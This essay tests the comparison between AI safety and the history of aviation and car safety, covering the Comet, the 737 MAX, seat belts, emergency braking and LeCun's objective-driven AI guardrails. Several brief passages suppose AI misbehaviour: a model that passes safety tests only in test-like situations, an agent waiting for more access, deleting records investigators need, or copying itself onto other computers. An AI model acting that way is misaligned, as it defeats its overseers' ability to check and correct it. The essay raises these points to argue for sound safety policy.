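Accident reports could also help if investigators recorded whether each part had met its specification. If guardrails often failed to do what their designers specified, that would suggest the machine needs better engineering. Accidents in which every guardrail worked as specified would instead support Leveson's view.

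Companies also repeat something like the Ariane 5 experiment whenever they move an unchanged model into a new product. If guardrails that worked in the old product still work in the new one without further testing, then much of the safety is in the machine.

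## How jet aircraft became safe

Airliners became safe through both better machines and the work of airlines, regulators and investigators. LeCun uses their history mainly to argue that it is too early to worry about superhuman AI. At a press event in Paris, he used the example of the turbojet in 1930. A *turbojet* is an engine that compresses air, burns fuel in it and pushes the aircraft forward with the exhaust. He said that people struggle to imagine how a technology that doesn't exist yet could be safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In other versions of the example, he sets the date at 1920.

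In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence. LeCun replied on Twitter that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make things reliable by refining them continually. In June 2026, replying to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, he likened a treaty against superintelligence to a ban on jet engines in 1920.

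Zuckerberg's 2016 remark that people built planes first and took care of safety later is a looser version of the same idea, and it is roughly right about the first jet engine. The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and first ran one in April 1937, in a factory at Rugby. The engine sped up out of control, and closing the fuel valve did not stop it because leaked fuel had collected inside and kept burning. The accident threatened only the people nearby, who ran for cover, and Whittle could change the design and try again.

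### The Comet

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC on 2 May 1952. It cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual. Exactly a year later a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed the storm, and the other Comets kept flying.

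On 10 January 1954 the Comet known as Yoke Peter broke up near Elba in good weather, killing all 35 people on board. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), BOAC suspended its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards, listed the possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely, and engineers made many modifications.

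Nobody had found the cause, but the board's chairman, Lord Brabazon, told the minister that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A second body, the Air Safety Board, also recommended that the Comet return to normal use. Brabazon sat on both boards, so the two opinions were not fully independent. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples and killed 21 people, and the government withdrew the certificate of airworthiness from the whole fleet.

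The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then took over the technical investigation. The navy used underwater television cameras to find Yoke Peter's wreckage and had raised about 70% of the aircraft by the end of August. Yoke Yoke lay about 3,300 feet down, too deep for the navy to recover much of it.

Meanwhile, engineers put a third Comet, Yoke Uncle, in a tank of water. They repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to reproduce the pressure of a flight, then let the pressure drop. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin filled with it does little damage when it bursts. With air, the cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb, destroying the evidence. The cabin split at the corner of a window after far fewer flights than expected. The cause was *metal fatigue*, in which repeated loads, each too small to break the metal, slowly crack it. Yoke Peter's wreckage showed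 the same kind of damage beside a window in the roof.

De Havilland had already tested part of a cabin for fatigue in 1953, and the result was reassuring. The company expected a Comet to last about 10,000 flights.

| Cabin | Pressurised flights, real or simulated, before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 |
| Yoke Uncle, in the tank | about 3,060 |
| Yoke Peter, near Elba | 1,290 |
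| Yoke Yoke, near Naples | 900 |

According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the test section lasted so long because engineers had earlier raised its pressure to twice the normal level to prove its strength. This stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been through the same test. In 1956 British regulators required makers to test for fatigue on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

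AI developers can make a similar mistake. If they train a model until it passes a safety test, passing the same test again is poor evidence that the model is safe, because the training may have changed its behaviour only in situations like the test. They need tests that were not used in training, much as the 1956 rule required a fresh cabin.

The Comet also counts against LeCun's claim that an AI catastrophe would take many stupid mistakes at once. The court found that de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. The company had designed the cabin to withstand more pressure than the rules required, and expert bodies shared its belief that this would also protect against metal fatigue.

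A novelist had already imagined the danger. TIME's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing *No Highway*, a novel by the former de Havilland employee Nevil Shute in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. But in the novel the tail fails, and the company's engineers could not have learned from such a general warning that they needed to change the windows. This supports LeCun's point that imagining failures is much easier than designing a machine that avoids them.

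### Engines, investigators and the accident rate

Later designers expected some parts to crack. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, had a *fail-safe* structure. If one part broke, others could carry the load, and the design would stop the crack from spreading. Modern rules combine this approach with regular inspections.

Regulators also require makers to damage new engines on purpose. In one test, engineers release a fan blade while the engine runs at full speed. The casing must contain the debris, and the engine must not catch fire or break from its mountings. In other tests, they fire birds into the engine and feed it water and hail. An endurance test runs for 150 hours, much of it at high power. These tests are both realistic and limited in the harm they can do, a combination Yudkowsky thinks is impossible with a superintelligence.

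Permission to fly far from an airport depends on how engines perform in service. American rules long kept most twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 regulators began to allow two hours, and later three or more, for aircraft whose engines rarely shut down in flight. For three hours, the usual limit is one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours.

At that rate, the chance that one of two engines shuts down during a ten-hour flight is about

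2 × 10 × 0.00002 = 0.0004.

If one engine fails, the chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006. If the failures are independent, an aircraft loses both engines about once in 42 million flights. Birds or bad fuel can disable both at once, so the real risk is higher. But regulators let airlines take more risk only after the engines had proved reliable, which is close to the gradual release of AI that LeCun describes.

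The people who investigate an aircraft crash don't usually work for the aircraft's maker or operator. Under international rules, their aim should be to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The United States created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and separated it fully from the transport department in 1975, so that it could criticise the department's regulators. The Comet crashes also helped lead to the flight recorder. David Warren, an Australian scientist who worked on the crashes, thought that a cockpit recording might have explained them.

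In 1959, American jet airliners had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures, though the fleet was so small that a few crashes made a large difference. Within ten years the rate was below two. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights worldwide from 2021 to 2025, or about 0.18 per million. That is roughly 200 times lower than the 1959 rate, although the two figures cover different fleets. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes the decline to new generations of aircraft and continuous incremental improvements, much as LeCun does.

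Accident figures for a single year are a poor guide to airline safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted 10 fatal accidents in 2024 and 4 in 2025, a fall from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. IATA, which counts differently, recorded a rise from 7 to 8. Accidents killed 394 people in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, and 241 of them were on board one Air India Boeing 787.

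The editor's note that TIME added to LeCun's interview mentions thousands of passenger deaths, which is a conservative figure. Jet airliner crashes have killed well over 20,000 people since 1959, although engineers learned little new from many of them.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing could draw on much of this experience when it designed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

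On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew landed safely after cutting the power to the motor that MCAS controlled, but their written report didn't mention this step. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond and let the MAX keep flying. That December, its analysts estimated that without a software fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the type within days, and the FAA kept it on the ground for 20 months.

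The Ethiopian pilots had also cut the power to the motor. But the aircraft was by then flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail surface by hand, and when the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. LeCun told his Paris audience that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. The crash shows that an off switch may not be enough if people use it too late or can't do the machine's job without it.

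Boeing also had the incentives that Zuckerberg expects to keep AI companies careful. It was liable for the deaths, its customers could buy from Airbus, and the crisis cost it around $20 billion. It still relied on a single sensor, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

The repair was ordinary engineering, as LeCun would expect. The new software compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time they show it too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull. However, both the Comet and the MAX kept flying after a first crash before anyone had fully addressed its cause, and it took a second crash to keep them on the ground until engineers had repaired the fault.

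### How far the comparison holds for AI

The worst air disaster, a collision on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. No crash could have killed everyone who knew how to build the next aircraft. LeCun thinks failures of AI will be limited too. *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be* quotes a post in which he wrote that almost no one believes that an imperfect attempt to make superhuman AI safe "will spell doom on humanity". But many experts do take that risk seriously. The failures of AI so far have been limited, but those of a superintelligence may not be, and the history of aircraft can't settle that question.

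Aircraft also tend to fail one at a time. The Comet investigators expected the fatigue life of cabins built to the same drawings to vary at least ninefold, so the weakest would break while most of the fleet was still sound. Copies of a program are identical, so they can fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it within an hour and a half. If a million copies of an AI model share a fault, the first failure may give little warning of the rest.

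AI developers can easily collect evidence about how their systems behave. They can record every step an agent takes, then rerun the same model thousands of times with small changes, which costs far less than building a water tank around an airliner. But it's harder to learn from these records why a model did what it did. The Comet investigators could trace a crash to a crack beside one window, but nobody can yet trace most of a large model's decisions to particular parts of its network. Outsiders also need the company's permission to see the records, and a sufficiently capable agent might delete them.

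Engineers understood aircraft much better than anyone understands AI models, although the Comet inquiry noted that there was still much to learn about fatigue. They knew enough to calculate stresses and to reproduce years of flying in a few weeks. Such knowledge is needed because some risks are too small to measure directly. American rules allow the most dangerous engine failures no more than about once in 10 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a maker would have to run engines for about 30 million hours without such a failure, which would take one engine more than 3,400 years. Engineers instead combine shorter tests with physics and the records of similar parts. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating a model's rate of dangerous behaviour from its parts.

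AI has only a partial equivalent of the power to ground a fleet. A company can switch off a model on its own servers faster than any regulator can ground an aircraft. But in the United States and Europe, no authority has to certify a general-purpose model before its developer releases it, so regulators have no certificate to withdraw. Meta, with LeCun's strong support, also published many of its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

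### Rules that come too early

LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive", PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*, he compared such regulation in the same interview to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

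The Comet's history gives him some support. The people who wrote the British and international rules had little experience of pressurised flight, so the pressure tests they required did not reveal the danger, even though de Havilland went well beyond them. Officials writing rules for jets in 1930 would have known much less. A ban on jets in 1920 would have been hard to define, because engineers were already testing turbo-superchargers, which use exhaust gas to drive a turbine and feed more air to a piston engine. A loosely worded ban might have covered those, and General Electric later drew on its work with them to build the first American jet engines.

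But aviation was regulated before the jet. An international convention signed in Paris in 1919 required aircraft flying between countries to carry certificates of airworthiness, and this did not prevent Whittle from developing the jet engine. A general British rule from 1948 already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be extremely remote. According to the FAA account, the Comet fell short of that rule, although it passed the specific pressure tests. Regulators could set the goal in advance, but they needed the crashes to learn which test would show whether an aircraft met it.

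LeCun objects mainly to rules on research, and he accepts that companies using AI in industry must obey the strict rules that already apply there, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. Aviation made a similar distinction. Whittle could run a dangerous engine in a factory, but an airline needed a certificate before it could sell tickets. This distinction made sense because an experiment endangered few people outside the building, but it works less well for AI agents that can reach the internet during testing.

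The reply to Fukuyama has the same weakness. Banning jet engines in 1920 would have been foolish partly because the world could survive even the worst jet accident. The comparison assumes that the same is true of AI, though LeCun can fairly say that supporters of a treaty haven't proved otherwise.

### What would make the comparison sound

The comparison would be much stronger if AI companies had to earn wider permissions as engine makers did. A new agent might start with reversible tasks on a closed network, and gain access to payments or outside computers only after building a long record with few serious failures. An outside body would have to set the limits before anyone saw the results, and count near misses like the Lion Air flight that landed safely. A good record at one level would still be weak evidence if the agent had only been waiting for more access, so researchers would also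 need some way to check its goals.

Companies would have to keep complete records and give them to investigators they do not employ or choose. The investigators would publish their findings so that competitors could learn from one company's failure, as Boeing learned from the Comet.

Regulators would also need the power to stop every copy of a model after a serious failure, and to keep them stopped until someone had found the cause and tested the repair. That rule would have kept the Comet on the ground in March 1954 and the MAX in November 2018. For models whose weights are public, the tests would have to come before release, because nobody could stop the copies afterwards.

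## How cars became safe, and who bore the early failures

Cars have killed far more people than aircraft, and no regulator could have taken them all off the road, so their history is a harder test of the engineering view. LeCun and Zuckerberg have both appealed to that history. The 1,000-horsepower car in LeCun's 2016 post, which Muehlhauser reproduces, had no brakes or seat belts. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun counted roads without speed limits among the early mistakes.

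Zuckerberg used cars to argue against delaying AI. In a live Facebook broadcast in 2017, he said that anyone arguing against AI was "arguing against safer cars that aren't going to have accidents", according to Shead in *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*. Zuckerberg agreed that people had to be careful about what they built but found calls to slow down "really questionable".

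LeCun's imaginary car lacks both brakes and seat belts. Real carmakers fitted brakes from the start, because a buyer would notice on the first drive if they were missing, but they sold cars without seat belts for about half a century, because a driver would notice a missing belt only in a crash.

LeCun is only partly right about speed limits. A British law of 1865, passed two decades before Karl Benz built his first car, limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Many people blame that law for holding back British carmakers, which supports his case against early rules. But Britain abolished its general speed limit for cars in 1930, then introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas in 1935, after more than 7,000 people had died on its roads in a single year.

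Drivers have also faced something like the unstoppable car. In August 2009 a badly fitted floor mat trapped the accelerator of a borrowed Lexus in California. The driver, a highway patrol officer, braked until the brakes overheated. Stopping the engine required holding down the power button for three seconds. He and three members of his family died. Toyota recalled millions of cars, and in 2014 it admitted misleading customers about the problem and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. Its engineers had given the car brakes and an off switch, but had not foreseen how a driver would need to use them in this emergency.

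### A falling rate and a rising toll

American records of traffic deaths go back to 1900. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The figures for the latest year come from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates car safety.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
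|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1955 | 36,688 | 6.06 |
| 1965 | 47,089 | 5.30 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 1.75 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The early rates are rough, since nobody measured mileage well. For 1923, FHWA gives 21.02, while the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65. But the improvement since then is far too large to be a measurement error. At the 1921 rate per mile, about 800,000 people would have died on American roads in 2025.

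Almost exactly as many Americans died on the roads in 2025 as in 1955, because driving had become about five and a half times safer per mile but people drove about that many times as far. More than four million people have died on American roads since 1900, about 1.5 million of them before Congress passed the first federal law on car safety in 1966. AI could follow the same pattern. If agents make half as many serious mistakes per task but do ten times as many tasks, the harm grows fivefold.

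The timing gives both sides some support. The death rate fell by a factor of about 4.5 between 1921 and 1965, before federal safety standards, and by a factor of about 4.8 between 1965 and 2025. So cars became much safer without a federal regulator, as roads, brakes, tyres and drivers improved. But progress had stopped by the 1960s, with the rate rising from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. It then fell by two-thirds over the next 26 years.

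### Seat belts, Nader and the 1966 act

A remedy can exist for decades before most people benefit from it, as happened with the seat belt.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1949 | The American carmaker Nash offers lap belts as an option |
| 1959 | Volvo sells cars with Nils Bohlin's three-point belt, the modern design |
| 1968 | Federal rules require belts in new American cars |
| 1984 | New York passes the first state law making adults wear them; about 14% of Americans do |
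| 2016 | Use in the United States passes 90% |

It took nine years to get from the modern belt to a legal requirement, and another 48 to get nearly everyone to wear one.

The lawyer Ralph Nader did much to bring about the requirement. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, he argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in a crash but preferred to spend money on styling. The companies mostly blamed drivers. Nader drew attention to the "second collision", in which occupants hit the steering column or the dashboard. Designers can make that collision less harmful no matter who caused the crash.

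General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised for this before a Senate committee. That September, President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The Act let federal officials set standards for new cars and made companies tell owners about defects. From 1974, companies also had to repair those defects for free. Early standards required steering columns that collapse in a crash and brakes with two separate circuits. But Nader's best-known example was weaker than his general argument. In 1972, federal researchers concluded that the Chevrolet Corvair, the subject of his first chapter, handled no worse than comparable cars.

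The courts changed their position at about the same time. In 1966 a federal appeals court held that General Motors had no duty to design its cars to protect people in a collision. Two years later another appeals court held that it did.

Crash tests gave companies another reason to improve after 1979, when NHTSA began publishing results and buyers could compare models. But companies also learned to design for the tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the driver's side front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested did acceptably, and makers soon strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did as well, because several makers had neglected the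 side that wasn't scored.

### How far the makers resisted

Carmakers had opposed built-in limits long before Nader. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to fit every car in the city with a governor, a hard-wired guardrail that would keep it below 25 miles an hour. The motor trade campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Since 2024 the European Union has required all new cars to have a system that helps drivers keep to the speed limit, but drivers can override it.

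Federal officials proposed a rule on automatic protection in 1969, but airbags weren't required in every new passenger car until the 1998 model year, nearly 30 years later. The Supreme Court wrote in 1983 that the car industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

Car buyers resisted too. General Motors offered airbags in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. Regulators required that 1974 models not start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers were so angry that Congress banned the requirement within the year. Some of the companies' warnings also proved right. Early airbags opened with so much force that they killed about 290 people, many of them children. One company, Volvo, let competitors use its three-point seat belt for free.

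LeCun expects builders to make AI safe because safety will make it more useful. Carmakers behaved this way when buyers could feel the benefit, as with better brakes. They were slow to add protection that a buyer might never need, and usually did so after a law, a lawsuit or a published test had changed what was profitable.

### How much of the improvement was in the car

Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of them. He also estimated that the technology had cut the risk of death for people in the average vehicle by 56% since the late 1950s.

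The death rate per mile fell faster than that, from 5.06 in 1960 to 1.14 in 2012. If Kahane's 56% had been the only change, the 2012 rate would have been about

5.06 × 0.44 = 2.2.

Other changes therefore roughly halved the death rate again. This split is approximate because Kahane's percentage covers people inside vehicles, while the death rate also includes pedestrians. The car's share also includes some of the effect of seat belt laws, since most Americans didn't wear their belts until states required them to.

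Those other changes included motorways, which separate opposing traffic and have no crossroads. The share of road deaths involving a drunk driver fell from 48% in 1982 to about 30% in recent years, after victims' families campaigned and laws became stricter. Medicine also helped. Ellen MacKenzie and colleagues found in 2006 that badly injured patients were about 25% less likely to die within a year if they went to a specialised trauma centre. Sweden has about a sixth as many road deaths per person as the United States, though its people drive similar cars. Swedes drive less, but they also have safer roads and stricter rules.

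The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the 1966 act had only shifted deaths from people in cars to people outside them, because protected drivers took more risks. Most later researchers found that any such effect cancelled only part of the benefit. But his objection also applies to AI, because people who trust an agent's safeguards may stop checking its work.

### Emergency braking

LeCun's example of AI that saves lives is *automatic emergency braking*, in which a car brakes by itself when its sensors detect that it is about to hit something. In his conversation with Manyika about how quickly useful AI spreads, LeCun said that these systems all use convolutional neural networks, the image-recognising networks he helped to invent. He added that Europe had made the braking systems compulsory and that this had led to "a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions".

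For that figure, he cites a 2015 paper by Fildes, Keall and colleagues, *Effectiveness of Low Speed Autonomous Emergency Braking in Real-World Rear-End Crashes*. They pooled police records from six countries and compared cars that had low-speed emergency braking, mostly the Volvo XC60, with similar cars that lacked it. For each group, they counted how often the car hit the one in front and how often another car hit it from behind, which its own emergency braking should not prevent.

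In one country, the equipped cars hit another car 21 times and got hit 84 times. The other cars did so 202 and 435 times. The estimated effect is

1 − (21/84) / (202/435) = 0.46,

or 46% fewer crashes. Across all six countries it was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 53%.

LeCun's 40% is a fair rounding of that result, but he describes it wrongly. He refers to frontal collisions, which include head-on crashes, while the study covered only rear-end collisions between two cars. The European requirement did not cover all new cars until 2024, so a paper from 2015 cannot show its effect. Fildes and colleagues describe sensors that use radar or laser light, and never mention neural networks. Volvo introduced its system around 2009, before the boom in convolutional networks, which LeCun dates to 2013. Many later systems do use cameras and neural networks, but this evidence doesn't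 cover them.

The estimate is also uncertain because it includes only 88 crashes in which an equipped car hit another. If automatic braking makes a car stop more sharply, other drivers may hit it from behind more often, which would make the system look better by this method even if it prevented no crashes.

Newer evidence is stronger and more favourable to LeCun. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the federal government, studied 7.7 million American vehicles involved in crashes for *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). It found that emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle in front by 49%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55%. Later versions of the technology worked better than early ones, as the engineering view predicts. But systems designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by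 only 8.5%. Carmakers supplied the data on equipment and helped direct the work, though an independent body, MITRE, did the analysis.

Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to make emergency braking standard on nearly all new American cars, and they largely kept the promise without a law. The systems they chose often worked poorly at night. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, told Carrier Management (2024) that pedestrian braking had not performed well in the dark. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires better systems by September 2029. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year, about 1% of American road deaths in 2025. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April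 2026) that carmakers still did not know whether or when the rule would take effect.

Zuckerberg is right that delaying a useful safety system can lead to deaths it would have prevented. But a person can want emergency braking and still oppose building a superintelligence. Emergency braking does one narrow task, and it worked well before today's large general-purpose models existed. His argument would apply to a ban on all AI research, but it is much weaker against a slowdown of only the most capable systems.

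### People who had not chosen the risk

Society survived every car crash because each one was local. Even the worst killed only a tiny part of the population, and the survivors could study the wreck, sue the maker and change the law. This did not help the four million Americans who died, and many of them had not agreed to accept the risk.

Most people killed in traffic in American cities in the 1920s were pedestrians, many of them children. Pedestrians still account for 18% of American road deaths, according to MITRE (2025). Buyers readily pay for their own protection but have less reason to pay for a stranger's, so market pressure works worst for people outside the car. Since 2005, Europe has required car fronts to be designed to do less harm to pedestrians. American regulators proposed a similar rule only in 2024.

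In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to stop it from interfering with the test system. Uber suspended its tests and changed the software, so the failure was correctable by LeCun's standard, but it had killed someone who was neither a customer nor an employee.

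### When a failure can be copied or can spread

Some car faults have affected millions of vehicles at once. The Japanese company Takata supplied many carmakers with airbag inflators whose explosive decayed in heat and humidity, which could make them burst and throw metal into the car. They have killed at least 28 people in the United States, where the recall covered about 67 million inflators. Every inflator had the fault, but they decayed at different rates and each hurt only the people near it, so regulators had years to act.

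Software can remove that delay. In 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep from miles away over the mobile phone network, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker who found the flaw first could have used it against many cars on the same day. But repairs can spread just as fast. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent most of them the fix over the internet.

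Leaded petrol, rather than any crash, may have been the worst failure in the history of cars. From 1923 oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and cars spread it through their exhaust. Doctors warned of the danger within two years. The industry defended the additive for decades, and the United States did not ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996. By then it had harmed the brains of millions of children, including those whose families had no car. Society could recover from this harm, but nobody could contain it at the scene, and such gradual damage did not lead to a quick correction.

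Local failures also make risk easier to measure. American road deaths come from tens of thousands of mostly separate crashes, so chance alone moves the annual total by only about 1%, and officials soon notice a real change. A machine that had a one in 200,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people, and otherwise harmed nobody, would kill an average of 40,000 people a year, close to the toll of American traffic. But it would almost certainly run for centuries without an accident, and nobody would survive the first one to make the machine safer.

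AI lies somewhere between these cases. When a chatbot gives one person bad advice, the harm stays local. But copies of a model share its faults, and an agent that can copy itself or break into other computers can spread harm in a way a crashed car cannot. LeCun may still be right that such failures will stay small, but the history of cars isn't evidence for that, because car crashes don't spread.

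### What the record would have to look like for AI

Road-safety researchers can calculate a crash rate because they know roughly how far people drive. AI companies would have to publish equivalent figures, such as how many hours their agents work and how many serious failures occur in that time, and they would all have to define "serious" the same way. Someone other than the developer would have to count the failures, just as police officers rather than carmakers record most car crashes.

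The rate would then have to fall as the systems became more capable, and faster than their use grew. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports that American road deaths fell by 64% per mile between 1975 and 2024, but by only 44% per person. If use grew fast enough, an AI company could report fewer failures per task while the average person faced more of them.

The worst single failure matters as much as the failure rate. If the number of people or computers that one failure can reach keeps rising, a falling rate is not reassuring, even if every failure so far has ended well. Investigators should also keep separate records of harm to customers and harm to people who never used the system, since the market protects customers first.

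Researchers could test Zuckerberg's trust in developers' incentives by measuring how long developers take to adopt known fixes. For each serious fault, they would record when a fix was first known, when most developers adopted it, and why. His trust would look sound if developers usually acted within weeks, before any regulator or court forced them to. If adoption took years, as it did with seat belts, people would be relying on early failures to stay small in the meantime.

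## Whether guardrails can be built into a machine's objective

Carmakers were slow to protect people outside the car, who were not their customers. LeCun wants to build protection for everyone into an AI's objective, so that it applies to every plan the machine considers. He calls this *objective-driven AI*. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the parts of such a machine, but LeCun has made most of the safety argument in later lectures. He presented the paper as a vision, not a technical design. He aimed to fit together ideas that, he wrote, had almost all come from others.

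### How the machine would plan

A kitchen robot built to LeCun's design might have to plan how to carry a pan of hot soup to the table while a child plays on the floor.

1. The *perception* module turns camera images into an estimate of the current state, including the positions of the pan and the child.
2. The *actor* proposes a sequence of actions, such as walking straight to the table.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
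4. The *cost* module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and adds up the numbers.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the process repeats until it finds no better plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

Engineers have used predictions this way since the 1950s and call the method *model-predictive control*. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain that LeCun's version differs mainly in that the machine learns its world model. A robot with a good model can predict what would happen if it spilled soup without having to spill it.

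The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and scores how undesirable a state is at that moment. The *critic* is trainable and predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. The robot needs a critic because it can simulate only a short time ahead. A puddle of soup harms nobody at first, but a critic with enough training would predict that somebody may slip on it. Another module, the *configurator*, adjusts all the others to suit the task and sets sub-goals.

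LeCun prefers giving a machine an objective to programming each behaviour separately. He argues that an objective is simpler to design than a complete behaviour and lets the machine cope better with surprises. If a chair blocks its usual route, a robot can walk around it without a new rule. His critics worry about this flexibility, because a machine that finds new ways to meet its objective may find some that its designers would have forbidden.

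### The planning rule

Let K be the cost of failing at the task, G₁ to Gₙ the guardrail costs and w₁ to wₙ their weights. The world model predicts each state s(t) of the plan, and the robot chooses the actions that minimise

K(s(T)) + Σₜ [w₁G₁(s(t)) + … + wₙGₙ(s(t))],

where T is the last step of the plan and the sum covers every step.

Suppose the task cost is 10 if the robot walks around the child, because that route takes longer. The direct route has a task cost of only 4, but it brings the pan close enough to the child to add a guardrail cost of 3. If the guardrail cost has a weight of 1, the direct route totals 7, so the robot takes it. With a weight of 3, the direct route totals 13, and the robot walks around. But if guests are waiting and the delay raises the task cost of walking around to 20, the robot takes the direct route again. Under this rule, a large enough gain on the task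 can always outweigh a guardrail.

A stricter rule would minimise K alone, subject to

Gᵢ(s(t)) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every step t.

The robot would then never trade safety for speed. However, if the child blocked every route, no plan would qualify, and the robot would need a fallback, such as standing still, which is fine in a kitchen but not on a motorway.

LeCun often speaks of guardrails as conditions that a machine must satisfy, which suggests a strict rule, but his published equations use a weighted one. In them, the actor minimises the sum of the intrinsic cost and the critic, each of which is a weighted sum of smaller terms.

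### What "safe by construction" would require

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) claimed that guardrail objectives could make objective-driven systems "safe by construction". Under the strict rule, the machine would carry out no plan that its guardrails rejected, even if a user gave it a foolish or malicious task. This guarantee would be valuable because designers would not have to hope that good behavior learned in training held up in a new situation.

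The guarantee covers only predicted states, so several other things have to be right before it protects anyone.

- **The machine must read the world correctly.** If the camera mistakes the child for a cushion, a guardrail about children does nothing.
- **It must predict correctly.** A robot that underestimates how far soup splashes will judge a dangerous route to be safe.
- **The guardrail function must recognise harm.** A rule about burns does not cover a child who trips over the robot.
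- **The search must respect the guardrails.** It must not return a plan that breaks one because it ran out of time to find a better plan.

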